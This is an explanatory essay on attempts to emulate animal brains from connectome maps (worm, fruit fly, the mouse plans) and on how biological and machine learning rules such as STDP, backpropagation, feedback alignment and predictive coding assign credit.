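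Models of the worm reproduce only its simplest behaviour. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began around 2011, can make a simulated worm crawl, but it hasn't reproduced the worm's full abilities to follow chemical trails, find a comfortable temperature or learn from experience. Its builders had measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and estimated others from similar channels in other species. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm can't react to what it touches. BAAIWorm, which a Chinese team published in 2024, connects the brain, body and surroundings in both directions. It reproduces the worm's zigzag movement and some basic use of sensory information.

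The table, based on figures from the same report, compares the worm with larger animals.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | complete | about 50% | crawling, simple responses |
| Larval zebrafish | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80% | some eye-movement signals, swimming with a moving scene |
| Fruit fly | complete | tens of thousands | activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
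| Mouse | about 0.2% of the brain | about 1% | activity in parts of the cortex |
| Human | less than 0.0001% of the brain | small samples, in patients | some large-scale activity |

### The fly

The fruit fly has the largest brain that researchers have fully mapped. In September 2026, Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, and called it the largest brain map to date. Google Research made the map with the Janelia research campus and others.

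An earlier map, of a female's brain, was the basis for the best-known model. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, which are even simpler than IBM's. Between incoming spikes, the voltage v of such a neuron drifts back to its resting level:

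v′ = −(v − v_rest) / τ.

The constant τ sets the speed of the drift. If incoming spikes push v up to a threshold, the neuron fires and v resets.

Suppose the threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, τ is 20 milliseconds, and each synapse adds 0.3 millivolts when a spike arrives. A neighbour that connects through ten synapses then adds 3 millivolts per spike, so three of its spikes in rapid succession make the cell fire. If the spikes arrive 20 milliseconds apart, the voltage leaks away too quickly to rise more than 4.8 millivolts above rest.

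The strength of a connection in the model depends on how many synapses it has, which the researchers could count on the map. Whether it excites or inhibits depends on the chemical the sending neuron releases, which a machine-learning program had predicted from the microscope images. The researchers didn't fit each synapse separately to recorded activity.

They first tested the model on feeding. When they activated its sugar-sensing or water-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted neurons that respond to these tastes and that a fly needs to start feeding. They also activated neurons throughout the feeding region to see which ones made motor neurons fire, then checked the predictions in living flies with optogenetics, which uses light to switch on neurons that carry a light-sensitive protein. The model also predicted how different tastes interact. When the researchers activated the model's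 touch-sensitive neurons from the antennae, the activity reached the small circuit that makes a fly groom its antennae.

These successes are impressive for a model with so little physiology, but they probably depend on the choice of behaviours. Feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, with fairly direct paths from sensing to movement. The wiring may determine much less about behaviour that depends on memory or mood. The model's neurons are also silent until someone stimulates them, whereas a living brain is always active. Inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect, so the model can miss some of what inhibition does.

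Eon Systems, where Shiu is head of engineering, has claimed that the model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy. The claim appears in its announcement of a later project, excerpted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. The paper's abstract gives no overall percentage. The meaning of such a score depends on what was tested. If only 10 of 100 neurons make a fly extend its mouthparts, a model that predicts "no effect" for all 100 is 90% accurate. Even a perfect score on these tests would cover only a small part of what a fly does.

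### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026, Eon announced that it had connected a fly brain emulation to a virtual body. Its video showed the virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae, and eating. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*, Eon said this was the first time such an emulation had produced multiple behaviours. Eon attributed the behaviours to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

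Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), a technical account that followed on 10 March, was much more modest. It described the project as a combination of existing brain and body models, which worked together in a loop:

1. Sugar on the virtual legs or mouthparts activates taste neurons in the brain model, and virtual dust activates touch neurons from the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response over 15 milliseconds.
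3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons. Two control turning, for instance, and another controls walking speed.
4. Separate controllers turn these signals into movements of the joints. A physics program moves the body for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

Only some of the parts came from the connectome, the map of the fly's neurons and synapses.

| Part | Source |
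|---|---|
| Connections within the brain | connectome |
| Whether a synapse excites or inhibits | machine-learning predictions |
| Motion vision | connectome and training on a visual task |
| Body with 87 joints | X-ray scan of a fly |
| Leg movements | controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Effect of a stimulus on sensory neurons, and of output neurons on movement | chosen by hand |

The brain model influenced when the simulated fly turned, groomed or ate, but the controllers calculated its leg movements. Eon compared this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry signals from the brain to the body, and the program used only a handful of them. The company called the visual input "decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour. Although the brain model could activate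 neurons involved in escape, Eon hadn't yet connected them to an escape movement.

An emulation of a fly's brain alone would leave out much of what controls the fly's movement, because much of that control happens in the ventral nerve cord, which is roughly equivalent to a spinal cord. Eon's model doesn't include the cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new embodied connectome reveals* describes a map that covers the brain, the cord and their links to muscles and organs. The researchers simulated signals travelling through this network and found that sensory neurons in a body part have the most influence over muscles and organs in the same part.

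Neuroscientists' main objection was that training can make almost any network look lifelike. Brunton, Abe and colleagues demonstrated this in *The digital sphinx* (2026) by attaching a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly. They fed signals from 148 sensors in the fly's body into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections. They then trained a separate artificial network to turn the worm's motor neuron activity into leg movements, rewarding it for matching those of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs.

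Brunton and colleagues left the worm's synapses unchanged, so all the learning happened in the added network. They argue that randomly connected neurons would have worked just as well, because the added network needs only a rich enough pattern of activity. The journal's editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but wanted more analysis and a better description of the methods.

Srinivas Turaga of Janelia applied the same objection to Eon in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. He said that any random network connected to the virtual body in this way might produce a walking fly, and that Eon hadn't published enough for others to tell whether its model was more accurate. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory suggested replacing the connectome with random wiring as a control, to see whether the behaviour persists.

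The objection is strongest for Eon's walking, because the trained controllers could move the legs whatever brain sent the commands, and weaker for feeding and grooming. The Transmitter reported that Eon joined the parts together with deep reinforcement learning, the method behind the worm-fly hybrid, but Eon's own account describes hand-chosen connections and controllers trained by imitation. If Eon's account is right, no network was trained to make use of arbitrary brain activity, and there is no particular reason to expect a randomly wired brain to trigger eating in response to sugar. Cowley's control experiment would settle the question.

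Shiu, replying for Eon, largely accepted the criticism. He agreed that the model was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon had also written that its results didn't prove that structure alone could reproduce all of a fly's behaviour. At the time of the announcement, the company had released code for the brain model, which was based on the 2024 paper, but not for the new part, the connection between the brain and the body.

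### What the large models leave out

Eon listed hormones, learning and the fly's internal state among the missing biology. A hungry fly reacts differently from a full one to the same drop of sugar, partly because neuromodulators change how their neurons respond. A wiring map can show a circuit for eating without showing whether the animal is hungry. Researchers have sensors for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals in these brains, so they can't yet measure most of the changes a model would have to reproduce.

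Most models also leave out glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, which help control the chemical surroundings of synapses. Zanichelli and colleagues say the importance of glial cells, gap junctions and many proteins for emulation is poorly understood.

Long-term plasticity is the most serious omission for any comparison with machine learning. A network with fixed synapses can hold information for a while if its neurons keep one another active, but it loses the information when that activity stops. It can't form a lasting memory or get better at a task, however long it runs. The mouse cortex simulated on the Fugaku supercomputer has no plasticity, so it can't learn where food is as a real mouse can, although SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* claimed that it "behaves like a real one".

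Plasticity is hard to add because a connectome shows the synapses at only one moment. Researchers have to kill the animal to map its synapses, so they can't map the same brain again after it has learned something. To simulate learning, they would need to work out the rules for how different kinds of synapse change and check them against recordings that last for days or longer, but most whole-brain recordings last minutes or hours.

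Smaller models can include some of this biology. Technology Networks' *Computational Model of the Brain Matches Animals in Learning* describes a model from Dartmouth College, MIT and Stony Brook University with plastic synapses and the neuromodulator acetylcholine. It had to sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task laboratory animals had learned in earlier experiments. The model made almost the same erratic progress as the animals, even though the researchers hadn't trained it on the animals' data. Through the model, the researchers also noticed a group of neurons with surprising activity that they had overlooked in the animal recordings.

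This is good evidence that a biologically based model can learn. But the model learned one simple task, and the researchers designed its circuits from general principles instead of copying a particular animal's wiring. Several of them have founded a company to develop such models. Nobody has yet shown the same kind of learning in a whole-brain model based on a connectome.

### How to tell whether a model works

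In 2009, Sebastian Seung complained that neither IBM's simulation nor Markram's had a clear test of success. Zanichelli and colleagues still list the lack of standard tests among the field's main problems, although researchers have begun to develop some.

ZAPBench, which Jan-Matthis Lueckmann and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests how well programs predict brain activity, using recordings of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish. A program receives a short stretch of activity and predicts each neuron's activity over roughly the next 30 seconds. Its score depends on the average difference between the predicted and recorded activity. Lueckmann's group is also mapping the wiring of the fish's brain, which should show whether knowing the connections improves the predictions.

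A model can score well on such a test without working like the brain. In 2024, Simeon and colleagues trained ordinary artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms. The networks learned regularities in the recordings that let them predict the worms' neural activity for up to about 20 seconds, without a detailed model of any cell. They received no information about what the worms sensed or did, and they had no bodies to control.

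Another approach is to compare behaviour. In *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI* (2023), Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which an artificial animal would pass if its behaviour in the physical world were indistinguishable from that of its living counterpart. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The test suits their aim of building machines with an animal's abilities. It is less useful for judging an emulation, because a model can produce the right behaviour through the wrong mechanism. The worm-fly hybrid would do well on a version limited to walking. It would presumably fail at other fly behaviour, such as courtship and flight, but only because nobody had trained it for those.

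The most informative tests change something inside the brain. Researchers can silence or activate the same neuron in the model and in the animal, then compare the effects. In the three-neuron example, all the possible connection strengths predict the same recordings but different responses when B is activated alone. Shiu and colleagues ran such tests using optogenetics, and the measurements of how signals spread between worm neurons would allow thousands more. The worm-fly hybrid would fail these tests because its neurons don't correspond to anything in a fly.

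A complete evaluation would combine all three approaches, as Zanichelli and colleagues recommend, and would also test learning. For instance, researchers could pair a smell with food for both the worm and the model, then check whether both move towards the smell the next day.

### The missing mouse data

The Decoder reported that Eon next planned to emulate all 70 million neurons of a mouse brain within two years, with a human brain as the long-term goal. Very little of the mouse brain's wiring has been mapped. The largest piece that researchers have densely reconstructed is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and the whole brain has nearly 600 times as many. Current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the brain.

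In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated the cost of mapping the rest of the mouse brain, as reported in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*. Imaging would take 20 electron microscopes about five years and cost $200 million to $300 million. Proofreading, in which people check and correct the computer's tracing of each neuron, would add $7 billion to $21 billion. That is $100 to $300 per neuron and more than 95% of the total cost. The project could take 17 years.

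Asimov Press now puts the cost at about $100 million and the time at about five years, because of three advances:

- Researchers can soak brain tissue in a gel that swells to twenty times its original size, which lets them trace connections with light microscopes instead of slower electron microscopes.
- E11 Bio, a nonprofit, has developed protein "barcodes" that make neurons light up in different colours, so that it is easier to tell which fragments belong to the same cell.
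- Google's PATHFINDER program greatly reduces the amount of human checking, and can proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour.

The new estimate is plausible but untested. It is about $1.40 per neuron, whereas recent zebrafish projects cost roughly $100 per neuron, so costs would have to fall about seventyfold. Costs have already fallen by more than that, from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map. At PATHFINDER's reported rate, proofreading a whole mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, which about 170 copies of the process could finish in five years if they ran day and night. Computers could probably do that, but it would cost much more if each hour also required an hour of a person's time.

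Even five years is too slow for Eon's plan. The company could fill the gaps with statistical estimates of the wiring, as in the Fugaku model, but the result would not copy any individual mouse's brain. A complete connectome would still supply only one of the three inputs. Researchers can record only about 1% of a mouse's neurons at once, and physical limits may prevent them from ever recording every neuron simultaneously at single-cell resolution.

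Zanichelli and colleagues propose a way around this problem. Researchers would first collect complete data on wiring, molecules and activity in worms, flies and young zebrafish, and use it to learn rules that predict a neuron's behaviour from its structure. They could then apply those rules to a mouse connectome without recording every cell. The plan works only if such rules exist and carry over to mammals. So far, nobody can reliably infer a neuron's function from its structure, even in the worm.

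### Stanford's digital brain

Other groups start from recorded activity instead of a connectome. In *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, Bai (2025) describes how Stanford researchers and their collaborators modeled the part of a mouse's brain that processes vision. They trained a machine-learning model on large amounts of brain activity until it could predict how the neurons would respond to images. Such a model is useful for trying out experiments quickly, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition it is a simulation, not an emulation.

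On 2 November 2026, Stanford launched a much larger project of this kind on the human brain. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) outlines ten rounds of experiments, each of which will add another area of mental life to a single predictive model. In the first, volunteers watch and listen to natural scenes, direct their attention, answer memory questions and describe what they experienced. Researchers record their brain activity with a powerful MRI scanner to see where it occurs, and separately with magnetic sensors to see how it changes over time.

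The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reported that the researchers plan to collect data over five years, and that questions remain about the model's feasibility and usefulness. One reason for doubt is the resolution of the data. Researchers identified about 16,000 neurons in the best-mapped cubic millimetre of human cortex, so a scanner that measures activity in blocks of about that size combines the signals of thousands of cells. University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy* describes a 2026 review that likewise concluded that the fidelity of digital twins in general depends on how much of a living brain researchers can measure, check and update over time, as well as on computing power.

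The Stanford model could still help doctors if it predicted how a patient's brain would respond to treatment, since that may not require knowing what each neuron does. But many arrangements of neurons could produce the same scans, so even very accurate predictions would not reveal the wiring or the strengths of the synapses.

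## How brains and machines change their connections when they learn

A brain model needs plastic synapses to learn, but whether it learns anything useful also depends on the rule that changes them and the information that reaches each synapse.

### Spike timing

Spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the rule in IBM's models, changes a synapse according to when its two neurons fire. Let Δt be the time of the receiving neuron's spike minus the time when the sending neuron's spike arrives. The usual formula for the change in strength, Δw, is

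Δw = A₊ exp(−Δt / τ₊) if Δt > 0

Δw = −A₋ exp(Δt / τ₋) if Δt ≤ 0.

A₊ and A₋ set the largest possible change, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how quickly the effect fades as the gap between the spikes grows. The simulations in *Learning structure of sensory inputs with synaptic plasticity leads to interference* set A₊ and A₋ to 0.15 and τ₊ and τ₋ to 20 milliseconds. With these values, a sending neuron that fires 10 milliseconds before the receiving one strengthens the synapse by 0.15 × e^(−0.5), or 0.091. A strength of 0.5 rises to 0.591, or falls to 0.409 if the neurons fire in the opposite order. A gap of 60 milliseconds changes the strength by less than 0.008.

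The formula summarises experiments from the late 1990s, including work by Henry Markram on rat cortex and by Guo-qiang Bi and Mu-ming Poo on cultured neurons. In the standard experiment, the two neurons fire as a pair 60 times, once a second. *Synaptic and nonsynaptic plasticity approximating probabilistic inference* reproduces this experiment in a simulation.

STDP is a local rule because it uses only information available at the synapse. A program can implement it by giving each neuron a trace, a number that jumps when the neuron fires and then decays. When the receiving neuron fires, the program reads the sender's trace and strengthens the synapse by that amount.

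In 2008, Timothée Masquelier, Rudy Guyonneau and Simon Thorpe showed that a single model neuron with STDP can learn to respond to a spike pattern that keeps recurring among random spikes. But the STDP formula has no term for whether the neuron's response helps the animal. If a mouse turns right in a maze and finds no food, STDP still strengthens the synapses that produced the turn, because their senders fired just before their receivers. This makes the mouse more likely to repeat the mistake.

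STDP can also destabilise a network. A stronger synapse makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire just after the sender, which strengthens the synapse again. This is one reason IBM's group had to limit the strength of its synapses.

### Reward as a third factor

Many neuroscientists think that a third factor helps determine whether a synapse changes, in addition to the spikes of the two neurons. The best-studied candidate is dopamine, a neuromodulator. In the 1990s, Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys given fruit juice. The neurons fired in response to unexpected juice. Once the monkeys had learned that a light or sound predicted the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead. If the juice then didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its usual rate. Dopamine therefore seemed to carry a reward-prediction error, the difference between the reward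 an animal gets and the reward it expected.

A simple three-factor rule is

Δw = η × δ × e,

where η is the learning rate, δ is the reward-prediction error, and e is an eligibility trace, a temporary record that the synapse was recently active. Suppose a spike pair leaves a trace of 0.091, which fades with a time constant of one second. The reward arrives a second later, when the trace is 0.033. If the animal expected a reward of 0.2 and gets 1, δ is 0.8, and with η = 1 the synapse gains 0.027. If it expected 1 and gets 1, the synapse doesn't change. If it expected 1 and gets nothing, the synapse loses 0.033.

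In 2014, Sho Yagishita and colleagues found direct evidence for something like this trace. In slices of mouse brain, dopamine enlarged recently active synapses only if it arrived between about 0.3 and 2 seconds after the activity.

The three-factor rule solves the problem of the mouse in the maze, but it learns slowly in large networks. Dopamine spreads widely, so a huge number of synapses receive roughly the same signal, whether they helped to earn the reward or made it less likely. Suppose N synapses vary at random from one attempt to the next and contribute equally to the reward. It then takes roughly N attempts to distinguish the effect of any one synapse from the effects of all the others. For the 50 billion synapses in IBM's first mouse model, at one attempt per second, that would take about 1,600 years.

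Real brains do better than this, partly because only a small share of synapses are eligible to change at any moment. Still, a large network learns much faster if each connection receives information about its own effect. The credit-assignment problem is working out which parts of a network caused an error and how each should change. In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (2024), Song, Millidge and colleagues describe credit assignment as the essence of learning for both humans and machines.

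### Backpropagation

Machine learning usually solves this problem with gradient descent. The program defines a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is, and works out how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each weight. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss:

Δw = −η ∂L/∂w.

The earlier example of an artificial unit received 1 and 0.5 over weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and passed on 0.6 when the right answer was 1. Now suppose that those two inputs come from hidden units, A and B, which receive the network's input of 1 over weights of 1 and 0.5. With a loss of half the squared error and a learning rate of 0.1, one round of training goes like this:

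1. The output is 0.4 too low, so its correction is +0.4.
2. Each output weight changes by 0.1 × 0.4 × the activity of its hidden unit. The weights become 0.84 and −0.38, as before.
3. The program multiplies the output's correction by the old output weights to get corrections for the hidden units. A's is 0.4 × 0.8 = +0.32. B's is 0.4 × −0.4 = −0.16, because B's activity lowers the output.
4. Each hidden unit's input weight changes by 0.1 × its correction × the input. The weights become 1.032 and 0.484.

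The output rises to 0.68, compared with 0.65 if only the output weights had changed.

Step 3 is backpropagation. In a deeper network, the program repeats it from each layer to the one before. In general, the corrections δ for layer l are

δₗ = (Wᵀₗ₊₁ δₗ₊₁) ⊙ σ′(aₗ).

Wᵀ contains the next layer's weights, used in the reverse direction. The factor σ′(aₗ) is the slope of each unit's rule at its current input. In the example, this slope is 1 because both hidden units are active. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying unit by unit.

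One forward pass and one backward pass produce a correction for every weight, and together they take about three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. Measuring each weight's effect by changing the weights one at a time would take a separate forward pass for each weight, or a billion passes for a network with a billion weights.

### Why brains probably don't use backpropagation directly

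The backward pass depends on the strengths of the forward connections. In the example, B's correction was negative because its output weight was −0.4. Biological synapses work in one direction, so a brain would need a second set of connections to carry errors back, whose strengths stay matched to the first set as learning changes them.

Timing is another difficulty. Backpropagation runs the network forward, stores every unit's activity, and then works backwards, so layers near the input have to wait for the corrections to all later layers. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* lists these separate phases and the stored activity among the method's biological problems. It also notes that backpropagation leaves a unit's activity unchanged while errors travel back, whereas learning signals strongly influence the activity of living neurons.

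The corrections are also exact numbers that can be positive or negative. A neuron's firing rate can't fall below zero, so a brain would have to represent negative ones some other way, such as with a drop below a background rate or with a separate group of cells.

None of this rules out an approximate version, and Valerio Francioni and colleagues reported some evidence for one in a 2023 preprint. They trained mice to rotate a pattern on a screen using two small groups of neurons, whose activity turned it in opposite directions. Signals in the neurons' dendrites carried information about error and reward, and their sign depended on which way the neuron turned the pattern. Credit assignment needs signals like these that are specific to each neuron, and dopamine alone could not provide them. The experiment did not show how the brain calculates them.

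### Feedback alignment

In 2016, Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed that the backward connections don't have to match the forward ones. Their method, feedback alignment, sends errors back through fixed random weights.

Suppose the random feedback weights to A and B in the example are 0.3 and 0.5. Their corrections are then +0.12 and +0.20. B's correction has the wrong sign, because its output weight is −0.4, but it makes B more active whenever the output is too low. The ordinary rule for output weights strengthens active inputs when the output is too low, so it pushes B's output weight up. If that weight becomes positive, B's feedback has the right sign. The forward weights thus tend to adapt until the random feedback is useful.

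A variant called direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through a separate set of random weights, so the layers can update in parallel. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, compare this broadcast error to a neuromodulator. They also explain that the method works poorly in deep networks because a hidden unit's effect on the output changes with the current activity of later layers, while the feedback weights stay fixed.

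### Changing activity before weights

In predictive coding, each layer of neurons predicts the activity of another, and separate neurons or signals represent the errors in those predictions. The network has an "energy", usually half the sum of the squared errors. During training, the program fixes the input and the correct output, lets the activity of the layers in between settle where the energy is lowest, and only then changes the weights.

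In the two-layer example, fixing the output at 1 creates an error of 0.4. A's activity then rises from 1 to 1.18 and B's falls from 0.5 to 0.41. These shifts reduce the output error to 0.22 but create errors of 0.18 and −0.09 in the hidden units. The hidden errors are in the same two-to-one proportion as backpropagation's corrections. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of its sending unit and the error at its receiving unit.

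This last step is local. *Introduction to Predictive Coding Networks for Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the settling is less local, because a neuron needs a weighted sum of errors from other neurons. The weights in that sum are the forward weights, so predictive coding still has the symmetry problem. Song and colleagues reply that matching weights stay matched, since both directions change by the same amount, and that mismatched weights can converge if synapses also decay slowly.

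Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, applies to any system that settles into a state of low energy, including some electrical circuits. The system first settles freely. A weak force then nudges its output towards the right answer, and it settles again. If E is the energy, β the strength of the nudge and θ the weights, the gradient of the loss is approximately

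(1/β) × [∂E/∂θ after the nudge − ∂E/∂θ before it].

As the nudge gets weaker, the approximation approaches the exact gradient. In the two-layer example, dividing the hidden units' errors by the strength of a very weak nudge gives +0.32 and −0.16, the same corrections as backpropagation.

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should stop copying backpropagation so closely. They think a network learns better when its activity settles fully before any weights change, which they call "prospective configuration". Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. It smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation weakens the path from seeing the river that both predictions share, so the bear will also expect less salmon next time. With prospective configuration, the activity of the shared neurons falls first. This creates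 a new error in the prediction of salmon, and the network compensates by strengthening the connection from those neurons to that prediction.

In simulations, prospective configuration beat backpropagation when the network had few examples, updated its weights after every example, or had to adapt to changing conditions. The tests were small and used pictures of clothes, a standard set of tiny colour photographs and three simple control tasks. Machine-learning developers usually average corrections over many examples before updating the weights, which removes much of the advantage.

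In an earlier experiment, people moved a stick to a target while a force pushed it one way on a blue background and the opposite way on a red one. After later trials in which they felt the "blue" force on a red background, they compensated differently on blue backgrounds, although those trials had not shown one. A network with prospective configuration did the same, because the force reactivated its hidden neuron for the blue context, and the connections from that neuron could then change. With backpropagation, that neuron was silent and its connections stayed the same. This is evidence that feedback changes activity before it changes synapses, but prospective configuration isn't the only possible explanation, because more abstract statistical models had already explained the same behaviour.

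### Performance at scale

Researchers had mostly tested these alternatives on small images and shallow networks before larger tests followed in 2026. In *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026) used the full ImageNet collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Lin and colleagues also used ImageNet. In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) trained a small language model. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained larger language models in separate blocks, with no error signals passing between blocks.

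| Method | Test | Result | Same network with standard gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium propagation (Kerjan and colleagues) | ImageNet, top-five error | 13.23% | 12.20% |
| Direct feedback alignment, ResNet-32 (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet, accuracy | 44.20% | 69.22% |
| Improved version, ResNet-32 (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet, accuracy | 61.28% | 69.22% |
| Direct feedback alignment, small transformer (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet, accuracy | 0.72% | 73.58% |
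| Improved version, small transformer (Lin and colleagues) | ImageNet, accuracy | 66.27% | 73.58% |
| Circular predictive coding, 8.7 million weights (Salvatori and Forasassi) | Wikipedia text, perplexity | 110.83 | 112.59 |
| Four separate blocks, 400 million weights (Moon and colleagues) | Web text, loss | 2.480 | 2.418 |

Top-five error is the share of pictures whose correct label is not among the network's five best guesses. Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next piece of text. Lower values are better for both measures and for loss.

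Equilibrium propagation came closest to backpropagation on ImageNet. In theory, a weak nudge gives nearly the same gradient as backpropagation, but nobody had shown that the approximation would hold up in a network this large. In tests on a smaller network, nudges of any strength from 0.0002 to 0.1 worked about equally well. This matters for brains because a very weak nudge would probably disappear among the random variation of real neurons.

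Lin and colleagues closed much of the gap between feedback alignment and backpropagation by giving each part of the network a small helper network that learns to estimate how activity in that part affects the output. In the ImageNet tests, they divided the networks into three parts and still used backpropagation inside each one, which makes the method less biologically realistic. On an easier image test, ResNet-32 reached 85.4% accuracy when split into four parts and 81.5% when split into 16, compared with 92.2% for full backpropagation.

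According to Salvatori and Forasassi, predictive coding's performance declines beyond about seven layers because most of the energy stays near the output, and early layers receive almost no learning signal. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, rescaled the networks and trained up to 128 layers, though only on simple classification tasks. Seely and Gould (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Predictive Coding*, let each layer accumulate its own past errors, and report matching backpropagation at depths of up to 128 layers. Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz (2026), in *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks*, found that with suitable scaling, predictive coding's gradients converge to those of backpropagation when a network is much wider than it is deep. The brain is also much wider than it is deep, which gives a theoretical reason for optimism that predictive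 coding could work there.

Salvatori and Forasassi joined a few layers into a loop instead of stacking many. Activity can go around the loop as many times as a problem requires, while errors travel through at most four layers. On hard Sudoku puzzles, their standard model took more passes around the loop when a solution needed a longer chain of deductions. Their language model did as well as the same looped network trained with an exact-gradient method, but GPT-3, released in 2020, had 20,000 times as many weights. For the language model, they also replaced the ordinary settling process with a mathematical shortcut that needed 150 or 400 inner steps for each update, which would take a lot of computation at GPT-3's size.

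In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, each block had the purely local goal of predicting the next piece of text by itself, and the later blocks barely improved on the first. The network performed worse than one trained in the ordinary way, and the gap more than doubled when the researchers divided it into four blocks instead of two. With four blocks, the gap was smaller in a model with 400 million weights than in one with 125 million, so it may keep shrinking as models grow.

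Backpropagation is therefore still the only method known to have trained very large language models. This is weak evidence about how well the brain's own method works, because researchers ran these tests on hardware and network designs that suit backpropagation.

### Training networks that spike

Networks of spiking neurons can learn, but spikes make gradient descent awkward. A neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold, and a tiny change in voltage on either side of it doesn't change the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't correct the weights.

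The usual solution is a surrogate gradient, which Emre Neftci, Hesham Mostafa and Friedemann Zenke reviewed in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019). The network still spikes normally when it runs forward. During the backward pass, the program pretends that the output rises smoothly near the threshold, for instance with a slope of

1 / (1 + k|v − θ|)²,

where v is the voltage, θ the threshold and k a constant. With k = 10 and a threshold of 1, a neuron at 0.9 gets a slope of 0.25 and one at 0.5 gets 0.03. Neurons that nearly fired, or only just fired, therefore change most. The program applies backpropagation across time steps as well as layers, because an early spike can affect the output much later.

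Man Yao and colleagues reported in *Spike-driven Transformer V2* (2024) that a spiking network trained directly with surrogate gradients classified ImageNet photographs with 80% accuracy. The simple spiking neurons in brain simulations can therefore learn a demanding task if a suitable program adjusts their connections. But this training is even less brain-like than ordinary backpropagation, because the program has to store the network's activity at every time step and then work backwards through time.

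### What evolution supplies

Brains also don't start from random connections. In *A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (2019), Anthony Zador argued that most animal behaviour comes from wiring specified in the genome, and that learning plays a smaller part than machine-learning researchers tend to assume. Many animals can walk, swim or hunt soon after birth. Oldfield mice dig a long entrance tunnel and an escape tunnel, while closely related deer mice dig short, simple burrows, and both do so even when raised in laboratory cages.

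But the genome can't list every connection. Zador estimated that specifying 10¹⁴ synapses among 10¹¹ neurons takes 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, about 600,000 times too few. It must instead contain compact rules for growing circuits. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck and suggested that it favours wiring patterns that work in many situations.

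He later tested the idea on artificial networks with Sergey Shuvaev and other colleagues. In *Encoding Innate Ability Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2024), they compressed trained networks into much smaller sets of rules for generating their weights. Networks built from these rules could perform nearly as well as the originals before any further training, even after compression by several orders of magnitude.

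If Zador is right, comparing an untrained network with a newborn animal is unfair to the network. One reply is that pretraining is the machine equivalent of evolution. Developers first train a large model on vast amounts of text or images, then adapt it to a particular task with far fewer examples. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. On this view, what an animal learns in its lifetime should be compared with what a machine learns after pretraining.

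The analogy between pretraining and evolution is useful but loose. Evolution mostly selects whole animals by how well they survive and reproduce, and does not correct each synapse separately. It also passes on far less detail. The human genome would fit in 0.75 gigabytes, while GPT-3's 175 billion weights take 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Pretraining also partly resembles a human education, because it gives a model facts and phrases that people wrote down, which no animal inherits through its genes.

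### Whether trained networks resemble brains

Networks trained by backpropagation often develop activity that resembles activity in brains, without being designed to. Brain-Score, a set of tests that Martin Schrimpf and colleagues introduced in 2018, measures this resemblance for vision. Researchers show the same pictures to monkeys and to a network, then fit a formula that predicts each recorded neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activity. They test the formula on pictures left out of the fitting, and allow for random variation in the recordings. The group found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to match the brain better, up to an accuracy of about 70%.

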